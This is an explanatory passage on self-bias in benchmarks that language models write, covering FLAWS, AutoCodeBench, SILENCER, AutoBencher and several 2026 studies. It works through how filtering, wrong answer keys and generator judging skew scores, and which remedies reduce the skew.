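Five models took the finished benchmark. Each received the PDF and could return up to ten passages, ranked by how serious the error seemed. A model succeeds at $k=10$ if any of them matches the answer key. For DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, the figures marked ≈ are estimates from a regression explained below.

| Evaluated model | Gemini's 448 errors | GPT-5's 265 errors | All 713 |
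|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | ≈39.2% | ≈28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | ≈26.5% | ≈18.1% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ≈24.4% | ≈16.5% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% | 19.8% |

All five models do worse on the errors GPT-5 planted than on Gemini's. Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may plant subtler errors or that Gemini may have filtered out fewer easy ones. Failed attempts to plant errors can't explain the gap, because Gemini had, if anything, more of them, and they would have made its errors look harder.

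The table gives some support to the second suggestion. The "too easy" check was supposed to remove errors that a model would find more than about 20% of the time. On average, the five models found 31.5% of Gemini's final errors and 21.5% of GPT-5's, so Gemini's check looks too lenient. GPT-5 also judged difficulty poorly. It found 53% of the 1,358 errors that it had passed as hard and then searched for. The search was easier than an ordinary review because it started from the fact that someone had broken a claim, but 53% is still far above 20%. These results don't rule out that GPT-5's errors were also subtler.

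The answer key may also contribute. It contains the changed passages and any others that the generator lists as wrong as a result. For the paper on collusion, Gemini listed five sentences that report the colluders' success, one of them a general summary of the findings. An evaluated model that quotes any of these gets credit even if it never noticed the altered formula. Listing more passages therefore makes it easier to get credit for an error, but Xi and colleagues don't report how many each generator listed.

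Returning more passages also helps, because wrong ones are not penalized. GPT-5 and DeepSeek usually returned nine passages, and Gemini four. When only the top three count, GPT-5's accuracy over all 713 items is 19.2% and Gemini's is 15.7%, so most of the 19-point gap between them at $k=10$ comes from passages ranked below third.

A passage counts as a hit if enough of its words match the answer key or if the model that planted the error judges it a match. Gemini therefore judges all answers on the errors it planted, and GPT-5 does the same for its own. The judge only has to decide whether two excerpts come from the same place, which leaves little room for favouritism. But if GPT-5 is the stricter judge, its errors will look harder than they are.

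Human labels suggest that this isn't the main explanation. On the 29 papers, both annotators agreed that the evaluated model had found Gemini's error in 41 of 145 cases (28%) and GPT-5's in 22 of 140 (16%). In the cases where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 91% of the automatic scoring's hits. Individual decisions by the judge can still be odd. On the collusion paper, Grok quoted the altered formula almost word for word, but Gemini, acting as judge, marked the answer wrong. Grok got credit only because the word comparison caught the match.

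### The two generators on each other's errors

The table allows the two-by-two contrast from the first section, which removes the difficulty effect. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 on Gemini's errors, minus its lead on GPT-5's errors, is

$$(23.4 - 44.0) - (13.6 - 30.9) = -3.3 \text{ points}$$

Measured in percentage points, the generators have a small combined disadvantage on their own errors, but in log-odds they have a small combined advantage, with a contrast of about +0.10. Statisticians often compare success rates in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a drop of ten points means more for a model at 20% than for one at 50%.

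When GPT-5 plants the errors instead of Gemini, GPT-5's success rate falls more than Gemini's in points but less in proportion. GPT-5 loses 13.1 points and Gemini loses 9.8, but GPT-5 keeps 70% of its original rate and Gemini keeps 58%. The two measures give different results because Gemini starts from a much lower rate.

Neither result is distinguishable from zero. If the four success rates come from independent samples, the standard error is about 4.7 points on the first scale and 0.27 on the second. A contrast whose sign depends on the scale is weak evidence anyway, and a benchmark builder who reports one should report it on both scales.

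### Leaving out same-model results

Xi and colleagues wanted a ranking that didn't depend on how models do with their own errors. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that evaluated model $j$ finds an error planted by generator $i$:

$$\Pr(\text{found}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_j+\gamma_i)}}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the evaluated model's ability, $\gamma_i$ is how easy the generator's errors are to find, and $\beta_0$ is a constant set at −3. They left out each generator's results on its own errors. With Gemini's $\gamma$ fixed at zero, GPT-5's was −0.49 for $k=10$, so the odds of finding an error are about 39% lower when GPT-5 planted it than when Gemini did.

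Averaged over all values of $k$ from 1 to 10, GPT-5's ability was 2.10 and Gemini's was 1.41, with DeepSeek, Grok and Claude in between. The order is the same in the raw scores at $k=10$. Gemini's estimate is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.84, because it is based only on the 265 errors from GPT-5.

Once the same-model results are left out, GPT-5 and Gemini each have results only on the other's errors, so neither model's results can show which set is harder. The estimate of −0.49 therefore comes entirely from DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, which planted no errors. These three correspond to the outside model C in the first section's example.

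The regression can therefore predict what share of its own errors each generator should find if it has no advantage or handicap in finding them. For Gemini the sum is −3 + 1.64 = −1.36, which corresponds to 20.4%, and it found 23.4%. For GPT-5 the sum is −3 + 2.76 − 0.49 = −0.73, which corresponds to 32.5%, and it found 30.9%. Gemini did 3 points better than predicted and GPT-5 did 1.6 points worse, both well within sampling error.

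This method assumes that GPT-5's errors are harder by the same amount, in log-odds, for every model. It also can't show why they are harder, because the −0.49 combines the effects of the planting, the generator's filters, its answer key and its judging.

### How a filter tilts the scores

Neither generator clearly did worse on its own errors, which is a little surprising because each had already discarded every error it found. That filter should lower the generator's own score more than other models' scores.

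Suppose a generator has a 90% chance of solving each item in one half of its benchmark and a 10% chance of solving each item in the other half, for an average of 50%. It tries every item once, and the builder discards those it solves. Most of the remaining items are hard for it, and it scores 18% on a new attempt. If the builder instead keeps only the items it solves, for instance to make sure the answer keys are right, it scores 82%. Another model that also averages 50%, but for which item difficulty is unrelated to the generator's, scores 50% either way.

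In general, let $p$ be the generator's chance of solving an item and $\bar p$ its average over all items. An item survives the first kind of filter with probability $1-p$, so the generator's expected score on the surviving items is

$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]} = \bar p - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{1-\bar p}$$

Keeping only solved items gives $\bar p + \mathrm{Var}(p)/\bar p$ instead. For another model with average $\bar q$, the score is $\bar q + \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)/\bar p$, where the covariance measures how much the two models find the same items hard. Real models find many of the same items hard, so discarding solved items lowers every model's score. It usually lowers the generator's score most, because other models succeed on somewhat different items.

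The effect was known before language models wrote whole benchmarks. In adversarial filtering, a builder uses a model to remove the easy examples from an existing dataset. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried this with 18 models on four datasets about inference and common sense. They partly trained a filtering model on the task, then trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the text. They removed the test examples that most of the classifiers got right and repeated the process. Finally, they tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

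Stronger filtering models made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. The model that shared its origin with the filter was affected most, usually falling several places in the ranking and never rising. Because people had written the examples, the handicap came from the filtering and not from a model's writing style. A separately trained copy of the filtering model was also handicapped, which suggests that a filter may disadvantage models closely related to the one that did the filtering.

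Phang and colleagues also found that the order of the other models changed with the choice of filtering model, partly because the models' scores were so close that a few examples could reorder them. The filters kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer. As with the failed plants that survive in FLAWS, an item can look hard because its answer key is doubtful. The models in these experiments had at most 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than today's, and most only classified text. The effect may therefore differ in size for current models, though its direction follows from the arithmetic.

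One possible reason the handicap does not show up with Gemini and GPT-5 is that their searches differed somewhat from the final test. The generators searched the LaTeX source, were told that someone had broken a claim, and got credit for a find only if it was a close word match. The evaluated models read a PDF without that hint and could also get credit from the judge. A generator could therefore miss an error in its search but find it in the test. The handicap may also have been present but cancelled out by an advantage from having written the errors. The published scores show only the combined effect. Testing all five models on a sample of errors from before the search would separate the two effects.

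### AutoCodeBench before and after filtering

AutoCodeBench has scores of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 wrote its programming problems, a small DeepSeek model removed those it could solve every time, and DeepSeek-R1 criticised the rest. Chou and colleagues expected the writing and criticism to favour DeepSeek models and the removal of easy problems to disadvantage them, which they called "push-and-pull". The table gives the percentage of problems that each of five models solved on the first try at each stage.

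| Evaluated model | Unfiltered | Easy problems removed | After the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9 | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1 | 25.7 | 31.6 |
| o3 | 46.4 | 28.1 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9 | 17.1 | 22.0 |

Removing the easy problems lowered Qwen's score by 22.8 points, the two DeepSeek models' scores by 21.4 and 20.2, Gemini's by 19.8 and o3's by 18.3. The DeepSeek models lost more than Gemini and o3, which fits the expected handicap for the filter's own family, but Qwen's larger loss does not. Differences in model strength are a simpler explanation for the pattern. If every model solves nearly all of the removed problems, the weakest models lose the most points because those problems made up more of their score.

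The numbers allow a rough check, assuming that Chou and colleagues followed the same problems throughout. Gemini's score could fall by 19.8 points only if the filter removed at least 29% of the problems. If it removed exactly 29%, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 had each solved over 99% of the removed problems, DeepSeek-R1 about 98%, Qwen about 96% and o3 about 91%. So the removed problems were no easier for the DeepSeek models than for Gemini, although they were harder for o3. Any handicap for DeepSeek is small here, perhaps because the filter was so mild.

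The critic is closer to a filter that keeps what a model can solve. Chou and colleagues kept only the problems whose tests DeepSeek-R1 rated as accurate and fully consistent with the description. If R1 misreads a problem, it may well reject correct tests, so the problems it misunderstands could disappear from the benchmark. R1 did gain the most at this stage, 7.5 points, compared with about 7 for Gemini and o3, 5.9 for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.9 for Qwen.

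Chou and colleagues were surprised that the critic helped o3 and Gemini more than DeepSeek-V3. This would happen if the critic simply removed broken problems that nobody can solve, because every score would rise by the same proportion and high scores would gain the most points. The scores did rise by similar proportions, between 22% and 29%, with R1 in the middle at 26%. Removing about a fifth of the problems, all of them unsolvable, would raise scores by about 25%. R1's large gain is therefore weak evidence that a model benefits from choosing the items it can handle. A direct test would have R1 attempt every problem and keep the ones it solves.

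A filter can also distort comparisons between topics. The small DeepSeek model removed about a quarter of the Python problems, but Chou and colleagues suspect that it missed many simple ones in less common languages, where its own skills are weaker. In their later results, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 87% of the problems in Elixir, a fairly rare language, and 42% of those in Python. The two sets started from similar material, because a model had translated the Elixir problems from unused Python ones. Much of the gap may come from a filter that couldn't write Elixir well enough to recognise an easy problem, so the scores aren't good evidence that Claude is twice as good at Elixir.

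Chou and colleagues used the evaluated models' results to select problems for AutoCodeBench-Lite, the shorter version of the benchmark. They dropped every problem that fewer than two model entries had solved, then took about 1,500 of the hardest remaining ones. Models from many developers influenced the selection, but not equally, because the original results include 17 entries for Qwen models and one for Grok. A problem that only Grok 4 could solve was certain to be dropped, while one that only Qwen models could solve passed this filter if at least two of the 17 entries solved it.

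## Experiments that split self-bias into its causes

In FLAWS and AutoCodeBench, a generator's score on its own items mixes the effects of writing, filtering and answer keys. A builder who wants to prevent self-bias needs to know which effect matters most, because each calls for a different remedy. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) separated three possible causes: the generator's wording, its choice of topics and its wrong answer keys. Their generators used BenchMaker, which much the same group had built.

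### Comparing a model with its peers

A high score on a model's own benchmark may only mean that the benchmark is easy. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide the score by the average score of $K$ reference models on the same benchmark. If $s(M,D)$ is the score of model $M$ on benchmark $D$, its relative score is

$$r(M,D)=\frac{s(M,D)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(M_k,D)}$$

Self-bias is the model's relative score on its own benchmark, $D_M$, minus its relative score on a human-written benchmark for the same task, $D_H$:

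$$B(M)=r(M,D_M)-r(M,D_H)$$

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own benchmark and the reference models average 60%, so its relative score is 1.10. If it matches their average on the human-written benchmark, its relative score there is 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10.

The seven generators were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen-32B trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Each wrote multiple-choice benchmarks for mathematics and for language understanding, and all seven took every benchmark. The human-written comparisons were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these values equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

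Some of the seven models had probably seen the human-written questions in training, which is known as contamination. A contaminated model does unusually well on the human-written benchmark, so its self-bias comes out too low and the other models' self-bias too high. A statistical test predicted each model's score on the human-written questions from its scores on model-written ones, and flagged models that beat the prediction. It flagged two models for MATH and four for MMLU-Pro. The test would also flag a model that does badly on model-written questions for some other reason, so it is not independent proof of contamination.

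Contamination distorts the figures for single models but not the two averages. The seven generators also served as the reference models, so their relative scores on any one benchmark average exactly 1, regardless of which models had seen the questions. Scores on the human-written benchmark therefore don't affect either average. The average self-bias of 0.103 means that the seven models' relative scores on their own mathematics benchmarks averaged 1.103.

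Differences in difficulty are harder to dismiss, because relative scores spread out on hard benchmarks. Suppose a strong and a weak model score 90% and 80% on an easy benchmark, and 50% and 30% on a hard one. Moving from the easy benchmark to the hard one lowers both models' log-odds by about the same amount, so neither has a special advantage on either benchmark. But the strong model's relative score rises from 1.06 to 1.25, and the weak model's falls from 0.94 to 0.75. If the strong model wrote the hard benchmark and the weak model wrote the easy one, their relative scores on their own benchmarks average 1.10, which looks like a self-bias of 0.10. If the authorship were swapped, the apparent self-bias would be −0.10. Part of the reported averages could therefore come from stronger generators writing harder benchmarks.

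### Wording, topics and answer keys

For each possible cause, Yuan and colleagues ran a separate experiment and compared the model's relative score with its relative score on the original human-written benchmark.

- **Wording:** the model rewrites the human-written questions without changing their meaning, and the human answer keys stay.
- **Topics:** the model writes its own questions, and then OpenAI's o3-mini rewords them and supplies the answer keys.
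- **Wrong keys:** the human-written questions stay as they are, and the model supplies the answer keys.

| Average effect on the relative score | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Sum of the three, before rounding | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong keys have by far the largest effect, accounting for 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are rough because the three parts add up to more than the measured self-bias, by a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding.

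The separate effects would add up to the total if the experiments had started from the model's own benchmark and replaced one part at a time until only human work was left. The topics experiment already serves as the last step. Subtracting its 0.025 from the total of 0.103 leaves 0.078 for wording and answer keys together on the model's own questions, which is less than the 0.092 for keys alone on human-written questions. One likely reason is that a generator makes fewer mistakes on questions it wrote and checked than on competition problems that someone else chose. The experiment with human-written questions therefore probably overstates the effect of wrong keys in a real model-written benchmark, though keys could still be the largest cause.

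The topics figure has its own weakness because o3-mini stood in for human annotators. If o3-mini makes the same mistake as the generator, the generator's wrong answer is marked correct, and the extra credit appears as an advantage from the choice of topic. Two of the seven generators come from the same company as o3-mini, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

All these items are multiple-choice, so no model has to judge the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that, in translation, judging added to the self-bias that came from writing the test.

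### How a wrong key rewards the model that wrote it

In a hypothetical example, the generator and a rival model both answer a benchmark of 100 items, 12 of which have wrong answer keys. That error rate is realistic, since o3-mini accepted 87.7% of the keys in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks.

| | Generator | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the key on the 88 sound items | 84 | 84 |
| Repeats the wrong key on the other 12 | 9 | 3 |
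| Gives the truly right answer on those 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Measured score | 93 | 87 |
| True score | 86 | 92 |

The generator appears 6 points better than the rival but is actually 6 points worse. The two models do equally well on the sound items, so the entire reversal comes from the 12 wrong keys. With these two as the only reference models, the generator's relative score is 93/90 = 1.033 with the wrong keys and 86/89 = 0.966 with correct ones. The difference, 0.067, is the self-bias.

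In general, if $w$ items have wrong keys, and a model repeats the key on a share $a$ of them and gives the right answer on a share $c$, its measured score is too high by

$$w(a-c)$$

This is 12 × (9/12 − 2/12) = 7 points for the generator and 12 × (3/12 − 8/12) = −5 points for the rival. Self-bias arises this way only if some keys are wrong and the generator repeats its mistakes, so a builder can reduce it by addressing either cause.

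The example also shows why a second model makes a better checker. If the generator answers its own items again, it disagrees with the key on 7 of them, and only 3 of those have wrong keys. The rival disagrees on 13, and a person who reviewed those items could correct 9 of the 12 wrong keys.

Rival models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

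Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of most models weaker than that model, particularly related ones, and lowered the scores of stronger models. So wrong keys also raise the scores of models that had no part in writing the benchmark, if they make similar mistakes. A ranking based on such keys is least trustworthy for models better than the generator, which are often the ones people most want to compare.

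### Why a model tends to match its own keys

Yuan and colleagues also give a short proof that, on average, models match their own keys more often than other models' keys. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question. If model $i$ writes the key and later answers the question independently, its answer matches the key with probability $\sum_y p_i(y)^2$. If model $j$ writes the key, model $i$ matches it with probability $\sum_y p_i(y)\,p_j(y)$.

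Let $E_1$ be the average match rate when each of $T$ models answers with its own key, and $E_2$ the average over all pairs of key-writer and answerer. For each pair, let $d_{ij}=\sum_y (p_i(y)-p_j(y))^2$ measure how far apart the two models' answer probabilities are. Expanding the square shows that the difference between the two match rates is half the average of $d_{ij}$ over all pairs, which can't be negative:

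$$E_1-E_2=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}(d_{ij})\ge 0$$

The difference is zero only if all the models have the same answer probabilities. Suppose model A chooses the first of two options with probability 0.8 and model B chooses it with probability 0.4. A matches its own key 68% of the time and B matches its own 52% of the time, an average of 60%. Each matches the other's key only 44% of the time.

The result holds on average, but an unsure model can match another model's key more often than its own. For example, if A always chooses the first option and B chooses it 60% of the time, B matches its own key 52% of the time and A's key 60% of the time. The proof also applies whether the keys are right or wrong, so it predicts more matches without showing how many of them are undeserved. It assumes that the key is one ordinary answer from the model, whereas BenchMaker's keys go through several checks.

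### Four remedies and what each one achieves

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, also called Silencer, uses several generators to correct one another. Three of its steps change individual items:

- **Shared topics:** every generator lists features that items could have, such as the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Each then merges all the lists and writes its items from the merged one.
- **Cross-paraphrasing:** a randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
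- **Key calibration:** all the generators answer each question. The one that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the key again.

The fourth step pools the generators' items into one benchmark, with more items from generators whose results look reliable. To test the steps, Yuan and colleagues added nine more reference models and a third task, commonsense reasoning, with the human-written HellaSwag as the comparison. They averaged over 1,000 random selections of generators and reference models, so the starting self-bias differs slightly from the earlier figures. The table also gives the correlation between the reference models' scores on the generated and human-written benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement.

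| | Maths: self-bias | Maths: correlation | Language: self-bias | Language: correlation | Commonsense: self-bias | Commonsense: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 | 0.110 | 0.648 |
| Shared topics only | 0.118 | 0.789 | 0.075 | 0.691 | 0.106 | 0.656 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.795 | 0.076 | 0.684 | 0.111 | 0.651 |
| Key calibration only | 0.111 | 0.830 | 0.058 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.658 |
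| All three | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 | 0.093 | 0.663 |
| All three and equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 | 0.018 | 0.783 |
| All three and weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 | 0.005 | 0.815 |

Pooling accounts for most of the reduction in self-bias. In mathematics, the three item-level steps together lower it by 0.02, and equal pooling lowers it by a further 0.08. Key calibration has a surprisingly small effect given that it targets the largest cause of self-bias, and in mathematics cross-paraphrasing has a slightly larger one.

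Calibration probably has little effect because it leaves most of the wrong keys in place. By o3-mini's assessment, it raised the share of correct keys in mathematics from 87.7% to 89.2%, which removed only about one wrong key in eight. The generator that made the mistake also makes the final decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku's keys improved most, from 83.3% to 88.4% correct, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's became slightly worse. Wrong keys could therefore still be the main cause of self-bias, and a builder who corrected them might gain much more.

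### How pooling dilutes self-bias

If seven generators each write a seventh of a benchmark, each has an advantage only on the items it wrote, so an advantage of 0.10 on those items shrinks to about 0.014 over the whole benchmark. The measured values are lower still, probably because the other generators' advantages raise the average each model is compared with.

| Number of generators | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
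|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-bias, equal pooling | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Self-bias, weighted pooling | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Correlation, equal pooling | 0.909 | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.937 |
| Correlation, weighted pooling | 0.912 | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.951 | 0.955 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few generators. Three bring self-bias in mathematics down to about 0.03, and going from three to seven adds less than 0.05 to the correlation. By contrast, self-bias under equal pooling stayed at about 0.021 when Yuan and colleagues increased the number of items per subtask from 50 to 200, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a systematic advantage.

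A pooled benchmark can favor its generators over other models even when self-bias is close to zero. If each of seven generators gains 10 points on its own items, each gains about 1.4 points on the whole benchmark, while a model that wrote no items gains nothing. The ranking among the generators is then fair, but an outside model scores slightly too low relative to them.

The weights come from an iterative calculation that starts with equal weights and computes every model's score on the pooled benchmark. It then correlates the scores on each generator's items with the pooled scores, gives more weight to generators with a higher correlation, and repeats until the weights settle. With three generators this hardly improves on equal pooling, because three sets of scores don't give a reliable consensus.

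The calculation gives more weight to generators that agree with each other, which is useful if each one makes different mistakes. But if most of them share a mistake, they get the most weight and the one that doesn't make it gets the least. This is a realistic risk because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share their errors. A group of strong generators could produce a benchmark with almost no measured self-bias but wrong answer keys that the generators share.

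Signs of contamination also make the correlations with human-written benchmarks harder to interpret. If four of the seven generators had seen MMLU-Pro, a generated benchmark that agreed with it perfectly would reproduce their unfair advantage. Still, the improvement appears on all three tasks and with a second generation method, AttrPrompt, where the full remedy cut self-bias in mathematics from 0.143 to 0.019. Silencer uses about 30% more tokens than plain generation, a small expense compared with human annotation.

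### Giving the generator material that the others lack

A builder can also prevent wrong answer keys by making the generator rely less on its own knowledge. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo resources that the evaluated models didn't get. For history, economics and science, GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it wrote each question with a short Python program, and the program's output became the answer key. For example, to ask for the derivative of cos(x), it wrote code that calls a symbolic algebra library, and the evaluated models had to find the answer without the library.

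Human checkers found wrong keys in about 5% of items, from 3% in mathematics to 7% in history. The remaining errors should also cause less self-bias. If a wrong key comes from an error in the generator's own knowledge, the generator will probably repeat the mistake when it takes the test, but if it misread an article, it may well answer differently without the article. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be easy to have GPT-4 Turbo answer the items with wrong keys and count how often its answers match those keys.

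GPT-4 Turbo wrote harder economics questions when it was given source articles. Without them, the best model answered every question correctly and the median model scored 95%. With them, the best model scored 68%. A generator working from memory mostly writes questions that it and similar models can already answer, so source material also makes it possible to test models stronger than the generator.

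Some of that difficulty comes from AutoBencher's search for hard topics. The system proposes topics, tests a model on a few questions about each, and uses the results to propose harder ones. To see how much the topics mattered, Li and colleagues asked people to write questions about the same economics topics, also with access to Wikipedia. The best model scored 94% on existing economics questions, 87% on the new human-written ones and 68% on GPT-4 Turbo's. The topics therefore explain about a quarter of the drop, and the rest comes from how GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions. Wrong answer keys can explain only a few points of the rest, because only 3% of the economics keys were wrong.

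The questions may be hard partly because they ask for details that matter little outside the article. One published science question asks how far below normal a carbon-isotope ratio in buried organic matter is, without naming the extinction event, so a model could know the subject well and still get it wrong. Source material helps keep the answer keys correct, but a builder still needs to check that the questions test something worthwhile.

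*SOMA* protects better against self-bias caused by wrong answer keys because it takes its keys from existing annotations. But it works only where suitable annotations exist, while AutoBencher needs only a reliable source, which is available for many more subjects.

### Results with newer generators

The generators in Silencer are now far behind the best models. Newer models should write fewer wrong answer keys on the same tasks, but benchmark builders also ask them for harder items. Several benchmarks from 2026 offer evidence on newer models, though none repeats Silencer's split of self-bias into wording, topics and answer keys.

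Three of the experiments had many models write items and answer one another's. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models design benchmarks, and its largest panel of models wrote and answered computer science questions. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents that complete tasks with online tools. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had eight models write questions about the meaning of ironic and playful Chinese online comments.

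If the models all write about the same number of items and each model answers every item, average self-bias can be estimated as the models' average score on their own items minus their average score on each other's. Each model and each set of items counts equally in both averages, so differences in model ability and item difficulty cancel. The table gives this average gap in percentage points, along with the largest gaps for individual models or families.

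| | Average gap | Largest negative gap | Largest positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchBench, computer science | −0.6 | −9.1 (Claude) | +2.6 (GPT) |
| DynamicMCPBench | +0.5 | −19.0 (MiniMax-M3) | +28.2 (GPT-5.4 mini) |
| Hong and colleagues | +12.2 | −31.4 (Kimi K2.6) | +34.4 (GPT-5.5) |

Zheng and colleagues warn that the individual gaps aren't adjusted for item difficulty. Claude's items were among the hardest in their computer science set, with 86% of answers correct, compared with about 89% for the other writers' items. That difference explains about 3 of the 9 points by which Claude did worse on its own items. Qwen models also did 3 points worse on their own items, but those items were harder by enough to explain the gap.

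The near-zero average self-bias in BenchBench is consistent with the idea that wrong answer keys are the main cause of self-bias. Zheng and colleagues removed items that a separate judge model flagged as ambiguous or wrongly keyed, and when two people checked 146 items, at least one found a fatal flaw in only 3.4%. With so few wrong keys, Silencer's results would predict little self-bias. But the models answered nearly nine in ten questions correctly, so any advantage on their own questions would be hard to detect.

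An average near zero can hide a large effect on one model. In *DynamicMCPBench*, GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on tasks written by its own family and 46.4% on the rest. Its overall score of 50.3% put it clearly in second place, but on other families' tasks it was level with the third-placed model. These figures imply that its own family wrote only about 15% of the tasks. The gap could exist because those tasks were easier, not because of self-bias. Either way, a pooled benchmark should also publish each model's score without its own family's items.

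In Hong and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 scored 97% on its own questions and 63% on the others, which looks like strong evidence of self-bias in current models. Part of that gap arises because GPT-5.5's questions were easier; the other seven models averaged 78% on them. Adjusting for the difficulty of each writer's questions and the ability of each model leaves GPT-5.5 with an advantage of about 24 points. Human annotators had confirmed the answer keys, so simple factual mistakes can't be the cause. But the meaning of an ironic remark depends partly on interpretation, and annotators who start from the generator's answer may accept that reading. People matched the key on 91% of a random sample from the whole benchmark, less often than GPT-5.5 did on its own questions.

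However, the 12-point average is weak evidence until someone recalculates it from the raw answers, because the published table contains too many round numbers. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, and these counts reproduce all eight models' published totals. Of the 56 scores on other models' questions, 44 correspond to an exact multiple of ten correct answers, when chance would produce about six, and Hong and colleagues don't explain why.

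Their main ranking sensibly leaves out each model's own questions, but this means that models take different tests. The other models averaged 45% on Llama 4 Maverick's questions and 93% on Qwen 3.5's, so Llama's score omits the hardest set and Qwen's omits the easiest. Going by these averages, the questions Llama answered were about 7 points easier than those Qwen answered. A regression like the one Xi and colleagues used for FLAWS avoids this problem.

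Golnari and colleagues took that approach, and it is a stronger test than their argument from GPT-4o's rank in DevBench. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate coding tasks, and about 600 from each passed the checks. They then fitted a regression for whether a model passes a task, with separate terms for the model, the generator's family, the programming language, the kind of task and the length of the solution. Another term measured any advantage when the model and generator came from the same family. They also ranked the models separately on each generator's tasks, and the lowest correlation between any two of these rankings was 0.91. Switching among these three generators could therefore swap models with neighbouring ranks, but could not reorder the whole table.

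## When the generator also judges the answers

A text has no single correct translation, so translations need a judge, unlike Silencer's multiple-choice items. In FLAWS the generators did only a small part of the judging, but Xu and colleagues had the generator do all of it. Each of three models wrote a set of texts, all three translated every set, and the model that wrote a set graded its translations.

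### Each model comes first on its own benchmark

The three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote 200 texts for every translation direction. Four directions were into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages with relatively little text for models to learn from. The other two were from English into Bemba and Aymara. The judge graded one translation at a time from 1 to 6, given the source text but no reference translation.

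Judges use such scales differently, so Xu and colleagues converted the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best. If $\theta_{i,o}$ is the average rank of model $i$ on the benchmark that model $o$ wrote and judged, and $n$ is the number of models, the self-bias of model $i$ is

$$\text{bias}_i=\theta_{i,i}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{o\neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

A negative value means that a model ranks itself better than its rivals rank it. These are the average ranks over the four directions into English:

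| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Every model ranks first on its own benchmark. Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550, so it ranked itself about half a place better than the other two models did. Gemini's self-bias is −0.261 and GPT-4.1's is −0.294.

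Xu and colleagues conclude that self-bias leads a model to rank itself first even when the other models' benchmarks favor a competitor. That is true of GPT-4.1 and Claude but probably not of Gemini. GPT-4.1's benchmark puts Gemini ahead of Claude, and Claude's puts Gemini narrowly ahead of GPT-4.1, so Gemini's first place on its own benchmark may be accurate.

The ranks also include many ties. Without ties, the three ranks in each column would add up to 6, but they add up to between 4.1 and 4.5, so equal translations must have shared the better rank. Claude's benchmark has the lowest total and apparently the most ties, which brings every rank on it closer to 1, including Claude's own. Measuring each rank from the average rank on its benchmark changes the self-bias to −0.26 for Gemini, −0.40 for GPT-4.1 and −0.44 for Claude, so Claude no longer stands out much.

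### Separating the writing from the judging

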